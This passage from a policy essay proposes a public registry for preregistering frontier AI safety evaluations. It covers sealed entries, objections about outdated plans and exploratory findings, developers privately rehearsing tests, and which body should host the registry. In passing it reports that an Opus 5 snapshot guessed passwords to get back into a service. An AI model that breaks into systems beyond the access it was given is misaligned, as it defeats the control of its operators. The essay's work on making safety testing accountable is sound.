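A registry could deal with the second and third problems by giving every sealed entry a public title and an opening date, for example "hacking test, next flagship model, opens 1 March". Five sealed entries for one test would then look odd, and an auditor could code any entry still sealed after its date as an omission. Solving the other two problems would require someone who can see the developer's test logs.

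Alternatively, the registry could hold the full plan and keep it private until an agreed date, as OSF already allows. This would be simpler and would let the registry's staff check that the plan was complete. But a registry holding every frontier developer's test plans would be an attractive target for spies, so it is probably safer to keep the dangerous parts out of it.

### Objections

Developers' most common complaint would be that plans become outdated within weeks, which is partly why Anthropic stopped naming tests in its policy. But a registry entry only has to stay current for one test of one model, and a developer can amend it as long as the old version stays visible. Tight deadlines are still a problem. Carro and colleagues say that their own protocol is not well suited to very short timelines, and companies often rush their last safety tests before a release.

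The table entry would take perhaps an hour to write, since the team has to settle most of those details anyway to run the test. For a repeated test, the developer could copy the previous entry and change the model. Carro and colleagues think their protocol is a poor fit for routine evaluations as well, because everyone already understands the methods. That may be true of a full six-phase protocol, but routine tests take the least work to register and are the easiest for outsiders to follow from one model to the next. Carro and colleagues also note that the UK's AI Security Institute says it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations.

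Another objection is that exploration finds the worst problems. Anthropic did not set out to find that a snapshot of Opus 5 would guess passwords to get back into a service. Vaccaro answers a similar objection by saying that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. In her field, an exploratory finding is weaker evidence because it may be a fluke.

Dangerous behaviour doesn't have to be predicted in advance to count as a finding. If a tester sees a model guess passwords, the model can guess passwords. Reassuring claims, such as "we looked for this and didn't find it", do need a registered plan, because they depend on how hard and how often the testers looked. A developer could register its open-ended red-teaming in a few lines, stating the number of testers, the hours they would spend, and a promise to report everything above a certain severity,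 without having to guess what they would find.

Developers might also fill in the form vaguely. Many trial registrations are vague, and the Evaluation Cards data suggest that AI evaluators leave out even basic details when nobody requires them. The registry could reject an entry that lacked a number in the threshold field or a rule in the scoring field. A better check is to give two people the entry and some invented results, ask whether the model crossed the threshold, and treat the entry as incomplete if they disagree. This takes staff time, so the registry should require few fields and check them properly. A form with 60 fields would put developers off, and they would answer most of it vaguely.

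The hardest objection to answer is that no one can tell if a developer ran a test without registering it. A company could test its model privately, register only the tests it expected to pass, and run them again for the record. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and his colleagues, who wrote of experiments costing a dollar and 30 seconds that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistration. She answers that preregistration is needed because experiments are so cheap that cost no longer stops anyone from searching for a good result. She is right about careless or self-deceiving researchers. She proposes that companies disclose their pilot tests, but a dishonest company that rehearsed in secret would leave some out.

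The registry can make rehearsing less useful. An independent body could keep a bank of test tasks and draw a random selection after the developer had registered, so that the developer couldn't practise on the exact tasks. This would be only a partial fix, because the developer could still estimate its score from similar tasks. Regulators and customers could also refuse to count any unregistered test as evidence that a model is safe. A developer would then gain nothing from unregistered good results. It could still hide bad ones, and catching that would take an auditor with access to its records.

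### Who should host it

Carro and colleagues say that somebody will have to maintain a repository of registrations, but they leave open who. The maintainer must be able to date entries, keep every version, stop developers from deleting anything, and publish a count of overdue sealed entries.

If developers hosted their own entries, they could change them later, and outsiders would have to search a dozen sites to find out what was missing.

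OSF is the easiest place to start because it already exists. It holds more than 100,000 public registrations, according to Vaccaro, and a safety evaluation as large as Gringras's has already been registered there. But it is a general research repository, so someone else would have to write the form and check the entries.

Reuel and colleagues have built a platform that identifies "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as names for versions of one model, and traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and metric. A registry would eventually need software like this. It could automatically match registered tests to published results and list the tests whose results are still missing, as the Oxford group's tracker does for trials.

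A government agency would have the most authority to run a registry. The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, and the European Commission's AI Office could do the same for AI safety evaluations. Two of Carro's co-authors work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The office could accept sensitive plans, but it would have to publish at least the title, date, threshold and status of every entry so that outsiders could use the registry to check system cards.

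The registry could sensibly begin as a short standard form on OSF, which regulators could adopt once a few developers had shown that it worked. Getting developers to register would probably be harder than hosting the forms. If large customers and regulators asked for a registration number beside each safety result, as many medical journals do for trials, readers could see which results in a system card lacked one.
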